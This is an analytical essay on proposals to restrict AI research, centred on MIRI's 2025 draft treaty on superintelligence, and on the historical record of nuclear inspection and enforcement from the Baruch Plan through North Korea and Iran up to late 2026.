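# Historical analogies for enforcing restrictions on AI research

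## The proposals to restrict AI research and the enforcement they would need

A research restriction is a rule that forbids, licenses or monitors the conduct or sharing of research. It could forbid chemists from publishing a better way to make nerve gas, whereas a product rule against owning the gas would still let them write about it. Several authors now propose research restrictions for artificial intelligence (AI), usually under an international body with powers to inspect. Both they and their critics argue from past government attempts to police dangerous knowledge in nuclear physics, chemistry, biology and cryptography. Those attempts show what inspectors were able to find, what happened to people who broke the rules, and how the rules burdened researchers who followed them.

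A regime can be good at verification and very bad at enforcement, or the reverse. Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreement. Enforcement is what others do to make parties comply or to respond to a violation, which can range from diplomatic pressure to prosecution to force.

Anyone who wants to stop a line of research can target materials and equipment, information, people or money. Materials and equipment are the easiest to count. In the nuclear case they include enriched uranium and the plants that make it, and in AI they include the specialised chips on which companies train their models. Information is harder to control, because people can share copies of a paper and still keep their own, and nobody can recall the copies. People also have knowledge that isn't written down, but a government can license them, question them, bar them from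 certain jobs or pay them to do something else. Grants, salaries and investment leave records, and much research stops when the funding does. The combination of targets a proposal relies on largely determines how intrusive its enforcement has to be, since an inspector can count chips without learning much about anybody's ideas.

### Why some authors want research itself covered

An AI system's capability depends on how much computation is used to train it and how efficiently the training algorithms use that computation. Limiting chips restricts only the amount of computation. This is the main reason *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes restricting research as well as hardware. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) means AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The paper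 comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit whose staff believe that ASI would probably cause human extinction if anyone built it with present methods.

They concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argue for it here because algorithms keep improving. On the estimate they use, the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold a year, so a limit on unmonitored chip clusters would have to keep shrinking until it reached ordinary home computers. They doubt that anyone could monitor those, and they think it would be wrong to try. Progress also comes in jumps, with no warning for inspectors. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was alone worth roughly two years of average progress. A different approach to AI might also need few specialised chips, and inspectors who count chips would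 then miss it.

The argument for controlling algorithms depends on the goal. Preventing ASI for decades does seem to require such control, because a limit on computation alone becomes less effective over time. Someone who only wants to slow the largest projects for a few years, or make them visible to governments, could accept that decline and leave algorithms unrestricted.

### The MIRI draft: who decides, and the limits on training

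MIRI's draft, published in November 2025, is the most detailed text of its kind. It has fifteen articles and a commentary that cites historical precedents for nearly all of them. The founding parties would be the United States and China, and other countries would join later. These two would form an Executive Council to set policy, approve inspections and adopt the budget. Under it, a Coalition Technical Body led by a Director-General would track chips, check their use and police research. Either Council member could veto the Technical Body's decisions.

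Article II defines ASI as an AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can test for that before building the system, so Scher and colleagues' agreement presumes that a developer who exceeds the limits without authorisation is aiming at ASI. An inspector then has to show only that someone crossed a limit, not why they did it.

The limits themselves are FLOP thresholds, that is, legal limits stated as the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

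- Above 10²⁴ operations, the draft bans training outright.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer must report the run beforehand, hand over all the code, give supervised access to all the data, and use only techniques on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors, physically present at the site, must both approve in writing.
- Below 10²², anyone may train without asking.
- For models that already exist, the draft bans further training above 10²³.

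These ceilings are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, three times the limit. Scher and colleagues set the limit low to leave a margin for better algorithms, and because no one can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it. They would rather limit capabilities directly, but use computation as the available proxy. The Technical Body could authorise larger runs for purposes such as medical technology or self-driving cars.

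Article V requires every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100 chips to be in a declared and monitored facility, so that compliance with the thresholds doesn't rest on trust. The H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia, and sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft compares such a cluster to what a well-funded university laboratory owns, so academic groups would be close to the limit.

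The limit of sixteen chips is based on how long they would take to reach the draft's training thresholds. One H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second in the standard format, so sixteen perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶. At that rate, 10²² operations take a week and 10²⁴ take two years. Real training runs get perhaps half the theoretical speed, which doubles those times. Someone cheating with one permitted cluster would therefore need two to four years to reach the main ban's threshold of 10²⁴, long enough for algorithms or staff to change or for others to become suspicious. The limit gives less protection against further training of existing models, because sixteen chips reach the 10²³ threshold in about ten weeks at full speed, or five months at half speed. Many strong models are already free to download, and the draft has to rely on something other than counting chips to restrict their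 further training.

Parties would have 120 days to find their clusters, move them into declared sites and register them, and would then update the register at least every 90 days. They would give two weeks' notice before moving AI chips. Article VII provides for inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and power measurements inside the sites, and for re-running some of the declared work to check whether the operator told the truth. If the Technical Body could not tell what a set of chips was doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

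Scher and colleagues based their monitoring design on their judgment in August 2025 that existing models did not obviously seem able to advance AI research much by themselves. Once models can do such research, inspectors will have to monitor what people use them for as well as what people train, which is a much larger job. The monitoring provisions are therefore probably the part of the draft that will hold up worst as models improve.

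### What the draft would forbid researchers to do

Article VIII defines Restricted Research as research that would materially advance towards ASI or undermine verification of the agreement. The first category covers better methods for training general-purpose systems, where they would greatly raise capability or greatly cut the computation required. The second includes ways of training a model across many scattered sites, advances in making AI chips, and the design of chips that are faster or use less power. Scher and colleagues include power because a data centre that uses less of it is easier to hide.

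A Research Controls division in the Technical Body, with a representative from each party, would sort all Restricted Research into two classes. Controlled Research may continue, but governments must monitor it and open it to the division's review. Banned Research is forbidden anywhere in a party's territory. Parties also must not assist, encourage or share Banned Research, and the text lists funding, hosting, supervising, teaching and publishing among the forbidden kinds of help. The ban therefore applies at all four points of control. One purpose of the long list is to stop a company from hiring someone in a second country to operate chips in a third while each government holds the others responsible.

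The draft permits and encourages research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks. This line may be hard to maintain because much of machine learning is general-purpose. A new optimiser, the part of the training code that determines how the model is adjusted, may work as well on a language model as on protein structures. The Research Controls division would decide which side of the line such work falls on, answer researchers' questions and, where needed, redraw the categories. In an emergency, the Director-General could move the boundary immediately, for up to thirty days before the Council has to approve the change, so a project could become restricted after it had lawfully begun.

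Article IX would have each country set up or designate a domestic agency to enforce the restrictions, with penalties for people and organisations that break them. The agency would keep in touch with researchers whose work is close to what is restricted, and would run secure channels for anyone who accidentally reaches a forbidden result. The draft also provides for international verification through interviews with researchers, monitoring of where they work, and auditors embedded in organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is workable because relatively few people have the skills to advance the frontier.

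Inspections of training runs provide another check. Medium-sized runs may use only techniques on the approved list, so an unfamiliar method in the code would be evidence that somebody had done restricted research. This is perhaps the cleverest provision in the draft, because it uses hardware inspections to detect research. But it catches only people who use their discovery in a declared facility.

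Article X adds protection for whistleblowers, including confidential channels and asylum, and allows any party to request a challenge inspection, a short-notice inspection of a site it suspects. Parties must not interfere with one another's verification. The United States and China also commit to separate verification efforts by their own intelligence services, using national technical means, the arms-control term for a state's own satellites, sensors and signals collection.

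Under Article XI, a state accused of a violation has five days to answer. If the Council confirms the violation, it may impose extra monitoring, require the state to give up hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend Protective Actions under Article XII of the draft. These range from trade and asset restrictions and visa bans, through appeals to the United Nations Security Council, to targeted cyber or military attacks on a facility where someone is trying to build ASI. Except in an emergency, a state must try the alternatives before using force. If it does use force, it must explain itself publicly, limit the harm to others, and stop when the targeted activity stops.

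Article III requires consensus for every proactive decision of the Council, including approval of challenge inspections. Read literally, this rule lets either founding member, the United States or China, block an inspection of its own laboratories, and probably a finding against itself too. The Council could put great pressure on any third country, but between the two founders the agreement would rest on the resident inspectors at declared sites and on each side's spying on the other. A party could also withdraw on twelve months' notice, although during that time it would have to cooperate while the others made sure that it did not keep the means to build ASI.

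### The precedents the draft names

Scher and colleagues chose their models mainly from arms control. The table is based on their commentary and, for the later articles, on MIRI's summary. Five names recur. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) limits the spread of nuclear weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out inspections, known as safeguards, to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) bans chemical weapons. START I and the INF Treaty were nuclear arms agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union.

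| Article | Subject | Precedents named |
|---|---|---|
| I | Ban on developing ASI | NPT; protocol on blinding laser weapons |
| III | Council and Technical Body | Board of Governors for nuclear safeguards; INF and the START treaties; Taiwan's inspection arrangement with the IAEA |
| IV | Training thresholds | Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974; Washington Naval Treaty of 1922; START I |
| V | Gathering chips into declared sites | Washington Naval Treaty; START I; CWC declarations; IAEA monitoring |
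| VI | Chip supply chain | IAEA monitoring; INF monitoring of missile plants from outside |
| VII | Checking chip use | IAEA cameras and seals; START I sharing of missile-test data; resident inspectors in American nuclear plants and slaughterhouses |
| VIII | Restricted Research | Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and its "born secret" rule; the wartime Alsos Mission; Operation Paperclip; deemed exports; arms-export rules on cryptography; Invention Secrecy Act of 1951; Asilomar conference of 1975 |
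| IX | Checking research | Enforcement chapter of the Atomic Energy Act; Energy Department procedures for sensitive data; International Science and Technology Center |
| X | Information and challenge inspections | CWC; intelligence provisions in nuclear treaties; IAEA handling of confidential information |
| XI | Disputes | CWC |
| XII | Protective Actions | Chapter VII of the United Nations Charter |
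| XIII | Testing new models | IAEA technical reports |
| XIV | Amendment and review | NPT; CWC |

The precedents that Scher and colleagues cite for restricting chips and training are nearly all treaties in which rival states accepted inspection of one another. For the research restrictions in Article VIII, they cite American statutes and regulations, two secret operations around the end of the Second World War that captured or recruited German scientists, and one conference at which biologists agreed to limits on their own experiments, but no treaty. For Article IX, they add a single international body, which worked by offering Soviet weapons scientists other employment. The draft therefore has plenty of precedent for states inspecting each other's equipment and for one state keeping its own scientists quiet, but very little for the combination it needs, in which states verify that each other's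 scientists are not pursuing an idea.

### Objections that the draft tries to meet

Scher and colleagues acknowledge several drawbacks to their plan. It would give up useful AI capabilities and the American lead in AI, impose costs on industry and financial markets, risk leaking sensitive information to foreign inspectors, and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse.

On the last point, the draft does centralise AI hardware and track researchers, and a government could misuse both. But they argue that if nobody stops the race, a private company will probably build ASI, and between one and ten people may control it. They think that would be a far worse concentration of power. They add that the United States already conducts extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear sites and restricts the publication of nuclear research, and that narrow legal powers, transparency and shared international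 control could limit abuse.

The comparison is persuasive only to readers who already expect ASI fairly soon. Anyone who thinks ASI is distant, or impossible with present methods, would be accepting guaranteed surveillance to avoid a speculative tyranny. The point about existing surveillance is weaker still, because it shows that the powers exist but not whether anyone has kept them within bounds.

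Scher and colleagues also explain why they reject less drastic plans. One is for governments to license AI developers, but they answer that no regulator knows how to make a very advanced system safe, so a licence would certify something that nobody can check. Another is to strengthen society's defences, but some technologies, probably including biological weapons, may favour the attacker. A third is to wait and stop later, but developers have no reliable way to know when a model is about to become dangerous. Scher and colleagues also reject a harsher option, destroying all AI chips. This would lengthen the time a cheat needs to perhaps a decade or more, but the world would lose the benefits of existing systems. Their draft, which provides for air strikes, is in this sense a compromise between the weaker plans and the destruction of all chips.

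### Milder and rival proposals

Other public figures have made less specific proposals. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, called in February 2026 for an international body something like the IAEA. Taken literally, the comparison suggests oversight of hardware and training, since the IAEA accounts for nuclear material and does not review physics papers. In June 2026 Francis Fukuyama, the political scientist, hosted an essay by Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI that argued for a treaty. Ro Khanna, a Democratic member of Congress, has called for a treaty with inspections.

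His colleague Yassamin Ansari went further in November 2026. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that she wanted Congress to rein in the leading laboratories, pause advanced AI development and ban ASI. A pause on development falls mainly on companies that train large models. Her short public statement is not detailed enough to show whether a pause would also stop a university group from publishing a better training method, but MIRI's text is explicit on this question.

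MIRI does not expect governments to adopt its full agreement immediately either. In the sequence its summary describes, the United States and China would first promise not to use AI for acts such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and each would begin to track chips and research at home. Next they would open secure channels between senior officials, disclose some information about their most powerful systems, and notify each other before major training runs. Only after that would they negotiate limits and test ways of verifying them together, and the research restrictions would come with the final agreement.

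### Where official policy stands

Governments are at most at the beginning of that sequence. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord at the White House on "super intelligence", his administration's name for AI. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to self-police. Its voluntary measures are internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, none of which restricts research.

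The United States and China held their first talks on AI in September, during their regular trade consultations, according to the Chinese commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). The White House said that the new "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, said he expected the two countries to use the dialogue to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release, and that they had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

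Even the planned US-China AI incident channel would need reporting systems and agreements that do not yet exist. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first need a domestic system requiring its companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. Triolo and the other experts VOA interviewed thought a notification mechanism would be possible but did not expect comprehensive governance of AI.

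Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Bessent announced that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. This agreement covers the use of AI and does not restrict research or training. Its status is uncertain, since VOA found it in no written statement from the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

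The Chinese and US governments set the next round of their AI dialogue for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report by the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. Whether the meeting took place is unclear.

Meanwhile, on 16 November, the US Commerce Department further limited China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres from which Chinese organisations rent computing power, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. MIRI's plan also starts with controls on equipment, but both sides would submit to the same limits, rather than one rival imposing them on the other.

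### The case against an international body

Trump put the opposing view most bluntly, telling leaders at the same summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" and would not allow anything to control or stifle AI (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026). He called AI almost completely good, with some bad elements that need careful management. Afterwards he said that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety regulations, provided these did not destroy trillions of dollars of value, according to Frudd's *Bessent* (2026). He seems to object to outside authority and cost more than to rules as such.

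Bessent's argument is about security. In the interview where he announced the military understanding, he said that attacks using AI come from Chinese models and that the best defence is for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. This argument against the United States slowing down alone is hard to dismiss, and Scher and colleagues accept its premise, estimating that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into a purely American pause. The argument is much weaker against an agreement that binds both countries, unless China could cheat without being caught, so the disagreement is largely about verification.

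Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, raised a more resigned objection. He thought the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most that relations with China allow, because China is near enough to the lead to believe it can catch up. That gives it little reason to freeze the race where it stands.

MIRI replies to objections of this kind that political will often appears suddenly, perhaps after a crisis or a near miss. That may well be right, but it does not show whether the enforcement would work once the will existed. The nuclear inspectors, on whom the draft relies most, have the longest record from which to judge that.

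## Nuclear inspections, from the Baruch Plan to Iran

The first serious plan for international control of nuclear technology went much further than anything governments later accepted. In January 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, the State Department set up a committee under Dean Acheson, its second-ranking official, to work out how the world might prevent others from building them. David Lilienthal, the head of a federal electricity authority, led the technical advisers, who included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. In March the department published their findings as the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), which historians call the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

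*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* argues that inspection alone would fail, using uranium ore as an example. If every country may mine ore for peaceful purposes, an inspector has to find out what a mine's owners mean to do with it, whereas if only an international body may own ore, any national mine is a violation, whatever its purpose. The report therefore proposes an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and run the plants that could make bomb material. MIRI's presumption about developers who exceed its training limits similarly avoids the need to establish their intent.

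The Authority would also have taken over research on atomic explosives. Countries would have kept all other nuclear research, under licences and moderate rules, according to *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*. Even this ambitious plan would have restricted only one narrow field of research, moving it to an international laboratory instead of banning it.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations. In *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he told the delegates that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead". He added "condign punishments" for violators and insisted that no country could use a Security Council veto to escape them. Under the terms, which the Australian foreign minister copied into a cable home (*Evatt to Chifley and Makin*), the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the control system was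 working. The speech was well received in public, but Time's *International Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates privately called the veto clause "unrealistic".

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, starting with an agreement to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks. Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow, cabled Washington about the proposal. Gromyko's plan would have required the Americans to give up their bombs before anyone could check that the Soviet Union was not building its own, whereas Baruch's would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory to inspectors while the Americans still had bombs.

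Gromyko rejected the American plan on 24 July. According to Nuremberg.media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021), an account sympathetic to the Soviet side, the Authority would have decided by majority vote, and the United States could count on the majority. That was a reasonable complaint, but better voting rules probably wouldn't have saved the plan. The introduction to a collection of Soviet documents, *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, notes that Stalin and his foreign minister Molotov did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. Stalin already had a bomb project under way, which led to a successful test in August 1949.

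### What governments accepted instead

The IAEA, founded in 1957, both promotes and inspects peaceful nuclear energy, but it owns no mines or enrichment plants. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) explains that the agency cannot punish anyone. Its 35-nation Board of Governors can report a state to the Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force. The veto that Baruch wanted to abolish therefore still applies to enforcement, the last and most important step.

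A rival state may refuse even a small number of inspections. In the early 1960s the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on nuclear tests. Instruments could detect explosions in the air or under water from far away, but seismologists could not always tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake. The Americans therefore wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites. By early 1963 they had reduced their demand from about twenty inspections a year to seven. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, suspected that inspectors would spy and offered two or three. The two sides also disagreed about how inspections would work. In August they settled for banning tests everywhere except underground, and underground testing continued for decades.

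Better instruments have since removed much of the difficulty. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes an international network of about 300 stations that detects acoustic waves and airborne particles from nuclear tests. Baker found no known major failures of the network. The 1996 treaty that established it would also allow on-site inspections, but the treaty has never entered into force.

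Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material. In return, they kept the right to peaceful nuclear technology, with help from states that already had it, and the five recognised nuclear powers (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) promised to negotiate towards disarmament. By Baker's count, only ten states are not now bound by a promise not to acquire nuclear weapons: those five, and five others that belong to no non-proliferation treaty. Any party can leave on three months' notice, compared with twelve months in MIRI's draft.

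The treaty explicitly protects peaceful nuclear research. It forbids the manufacture of nuclear weapons but doesn't make clear when weapons research becomes manufacture, and inspectors' authority depends mainly on nuclear material being present. It would be very hard to enforce the treaty against physicists doing bomb calculations on paper.

### How safeguards work

A state begins by declaring its nuclear material and the facilities that hold it. It gives the IAEA the design of each facility, and inspectors compare the building with the drawings. The operator then keeps accounts, as a warehouse would, and periodically measures the actual stock. Inspectors look at the difference between the two, which they call material unaccounted for:

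Material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − measured closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 1,000 kg of uranium, receives 500 kg and ships 480 kg. It should have 1,020 kg left. If the operator measures 1,018 kg, 2 kg are unaccounted for. Someone may have taken them, but the scales may also be slightly off, or material may have stuck to the pipes. Inspectors check whether the gap is larger than normal measurement error. This test is weak at very large plants. If a plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and its measurements are uncertain by 1 per cent, the uncertainty is 80 kg, enough for about ten bombs.

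Seals and cameras save inspectors from measuring everything again at each visit. An inspector measures the contents of a container, puts a tamper-evident seal on it and leaves a camera recording the storage area. If the seal is intact at the next visit and the recording shows nothing unusual, the earlier measurement still stands. Inspectors call this "continuity of knowledge". If they lose it, they have to verify the contents again.

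The IAEA bases its inspection goals on the amount of nuclear material and the time a cheater would need to turn it into a bomb. A "significant quantity" is roughly the amount at which the agency cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb, allowing for manufacturing losses. A timeliness goal is how soon inspectors aim to detect that this much material is missing.

| Material | Significant quantity | Standard timeliness goal |
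|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 1 month |
| Unused highly enriched uranium (20 per cent uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month |
| Plutonium still in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 1 year |

Inspectors usually check a random sample. Imagine a store of 300 containers in which the operator has replaced the contents of ten with something harmless. The inspectors test 60, one in five. Each dummy has a four-in-five chance of escaping, so the chance that all ten escape is about 0.8¹⁰, or 11 per cent. The inspectors have about an 89 per cent chance of finding at least one. (The exact figure is 89.7 per cent, because they don't test the same container twice.)

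The odds get worse if the operator needs fewer containers. With only four dummies, the same sample finds one about 59 per cent of the time. To have a 90 per cent chance of detection, inspectors need to test roughly

n = N × (1 − 0.1^(1/d))

containers, where N is the number in the store and d is the number of dummies. For ten dummies among 300, that means 62 containers. For four it means about 131. An operator could also take a little from every container, and then the accuracy of the instruments matters more than the size of the sample.

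All of this assumes that the dummies are among the 300 containers on the list. If the operator keeps material in a building that inspectors don't know about, they won't find it by sampling the declared store.

### Iraq and the search for undeclared sites

Iraq had joined the NPT and let inspectors check its declared reactor fuel at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. Israel bombed a reactor there in 1981, and Iraq responded by expanding its weapons programme and hiding it. Its engineers developed uranium enrichment partly in other buildings at Tuwaitha. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq began a crash project to extract highly enriched uranium from the inspected reactor fuel. Coalition bombing stopped that project in early 1991.

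Routine inspections had missed Iraq's secret nuclear programme. Inspectors uncovered it, with help from defectors and national intelligence services, only after Iraq lost the war and the Security Council gave them the right to go almost anywhere. In June 1991 they photographed trucks carrying enrichment equipment away from a site while Iraqi guards fired over their heads. They then spent years dismantling the programme while Iraq was under sanctions and the threat of renewed bombing. This was probably the most effective enforcement in the history of safeguards, but it depended on Iraq's defeat in the war.

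The failure led to better inspection. Baker found that the older safeguards repeatedly missed undeclared facilities, and that Iraq's near success persuaded governments to strengthen them. This led to the Additional Protocol of 1997, an optional agreement that a state can add to its ordinary safeguards. A state that adopts it must declare much more, including uranium mines and workshops that make centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit with a day's notice, or two hours' notice for a building on a site where they already are. They can also wipe surfaces and test the dust for traces of enriched uranium or plutonium.

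The protocol also covers some research. States must report development work on enrichment, reprocessing and other parts of the fuel cycle, even if it uses no nuclear material. This requirement is about as close as nuclear inspectors have come to the monitoring in Articles VIII and IX of MIRI's draft. But the protocol's negotiators deliberately excluded theoretical and basic scientific research, the kind of work that might produce a new training algorithm.

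Baker found no known major failure where ordinary safeguards and the Additional Protocol were both in force. That is encouraging, but few attempts to cheat under both are known, and a successful secret programme would not appear in the record. The protocol is also optional, so a government that plans to cheat can decline to join it.

Iraq also shows that a correct inspection result may not settle a dispute. In March 2003 the IAEA told the Security Council that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme. The United States and its allies invaded that month, partly on the claim that Iraq had such a programme, but their own search afterwards found none.

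### North Korea

The inspectors did much better in North Korea. In 1992 the country declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, in a single operation in 1990. IAEA laboratories tested samples from the separation plant. One form of plutonium decays into the element americium at a known rate, so the proportion of americium shows when the plutonium was last separated. The results indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium several times over several years. American satellite photographs also showed what looked like two hidden waste sites.

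The IAEA asked to inspect these sites. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 announced that it would leave the NPT. The agency's Board reported North Korea to the Security Council, which passed a resolution asking it to comply but imposed no penalty. The United States then negotiated directly with North Korea, which agreed in 1994 to freeze its plutonium production in exchange for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. Inspectors stayed to watch the frozen plant.

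That arrangement held for eight years. In 2002 American officials accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment, the deal collapsed, and North Korea expelled the inspectors. It left the treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006. The Security Council imposed its first sanctions on the nuclear programme only after that test, and North Korea still has nuclear weapons. The IAEA had found the original violation more than thirteen years before the test, so lack of warning does not explain the outcome.

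### South Africa and Libya

South Africa built six bombs without breaking the NPT, because it had not joined. In 1977, a Soviet satellite spotted preparations for a test in the Kalahari desert. The Soviet Union alerted the United States, and together with other governments they pressed South Africa to call off the test. South Africa called it off but went on building bombs.

South Africa gave up its nuclear weapons for its own reasons, as the Cold War ended, the war on its borders wound down and white minority rule neared its end. The government dismantled the bombs, joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 and revealed the programme in 1993. IAEA inspectors used the enrichment plant's old operating records to estimate how much uranium it had produced, and compared that with the remaining stock. They found no sign that South Africa had withheld any. This kind of check is slow,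 and the inspectors could do it only because the government wanted them to succeed.

Libya, a party to the NPT, secretly bought centrifuge equipment from the smuggling network of A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer. American and British intelligence detected the purchases, which the IAEA had missed. In October 2003 the two governments had a ship carrying centrifuge parts diverted to Italy. Libya's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, was already negotiating with both governments, and in December he agreed to give up the nuclear programme. American and British teams removed the equipment, IAEA inspectors verified the result, and Western governments lifted sanctions.

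In 2011, NATO air strikes helped Libyan rebels overthrow Gaddafi. North Korean officials have since cited his fate as a reason to keep their nuclear weapons. Enforcement fully succeeded in ending Libya's nuclear program, but it may have made it harder to persuade other governments to disarm.

### Iran: two decades of inspection and sanctions

Iran combines nearly every problem in the other cases. Wasil and colleagues recount that an exiled opposition group exposed a secret nuclear programme there in 2002, and that IAEA inspectors then found Iran had violated its obligations. The IAEA's Board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the Council ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear activities and passed a series of sanctions when Iran did not comply.

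The pressure led to a deal in 2015, in which Iran accepted extensive inspections and limits on its programme in exchange for relief from sanctions. In 2018 the United States withdrew, arguing that the limits were too weak and did not cover missiles. Wasil and colleagues note that IAEA reports showed Iran keeping to the deal at first, but it began to abandon its commitments as American sanctions increased. The agreement failed even though the inspection system worked, because one of the enforcers stopped giving Iran the sanctions relief it had been promised.

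On 12 June 2025, after years of investigation, the IAEA Board found Iran in non-compliance over uranium traces at undeclared sites. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* notes that the Board needed a separate resolution to report this to the Security Council. It had not passed one when Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day. The Israeli campaign also killed nuclear scientists. The United States attacked three sites on 22 June.

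The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three of Iran's enrichment plants known to be operating, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026). They also ended most inspections. According to an IAEA chronology printed by the Iranian news site Tabnak in November 2026, the agency withdrew its inspectors at the end of June for their safety, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. In September the two sides agreed in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections. By November 2025 inspectors had visited many of the undamaged facilities, according to a statement to the Board by Rafael Grossi, the agency's Director General (IAEA, 2025). Iran declared the Cairo agreement void on 20 November, the day the Board adopted another resolution on its programme.

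A new war began on 28 February 2026, and strikes again hit nuclear facilities, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The IAEA stopped all field work in Iran that month. It managed a routine inspection of the Bushehr power station around the start of June, but Grossi acknowledged in his 8 June statement (IAEA, 2026) that the agency had lost continuity of knowledge of the material at the bombed sites.

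Before the strikes, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent, the most worrying part of its stock. If it were all at 60 per cent, it would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Before June 2025, inspectors could account for this stock to a fraction of a kilogram. The agency believes that over 200 kg remains at one site, but inspectors have not been able to check. The attacks set back Iran's ability to enrich more uranium, but they also caused inspectors to lose track of what it already had.

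### Iran in late 2026

The Board finally reported Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. Russia and China voted against, and either can veto action by the Council. The American ambassador argued that the vote was needed to show that safeguards obligations "are not optional". But the Arms Control Association and The Straits Times both point out that the Council is unlikely to act. The same procedure led to sanctions in 2006 because Russia and China were then willing to accept them.

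In its report of 13 November, the IAEA said it could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared nuclear material in peaceful use, but it did not find that Iran had diverted any. Murphy reports that the agency inspected only Bushehr in the last quarter, and that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". The four countries said inspectors were ready to return and faced no technical obstacle. Iran's ambassador had argued in September that safe access to the bombed sites was "materially impossible".

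Iran's wider objection is that nobody should expect it to tell countries that may bomb it where its material is. It told the IAEA that talks on monitoring could not proceed under threat of attack, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026), though it also said it intended to resume full safeguards once conditions allowed. On 29 November its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said that the IAEA could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes. He added that Iran had built underground sites because of the threat of attack, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026).

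The complaint about the IAEA is at least partly unfair, since Grossi told the Board in June that an attack on any nuclear facility was unacceptable. Iran also has an obvious interest in hiding its stock if it wants a bomb. But the locations a country declares to inspectors are also useful to an air force choosing targets. MIRI's draft has the same problem, because governments that took its provision for military attacks seriously might be slower to declare where their chips are.

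### Inspections between the superpowers

The United States and the Soviet Union verified limits on their nuclear arsenals themselves, without an international inspectorate. Their first agreements, in 1972, relied on national technical means such as satellites. The INF Treaty of 1987, which banned a class of land-based missiles, added on-site inspections. For thirteen years, each side stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants to check vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile.

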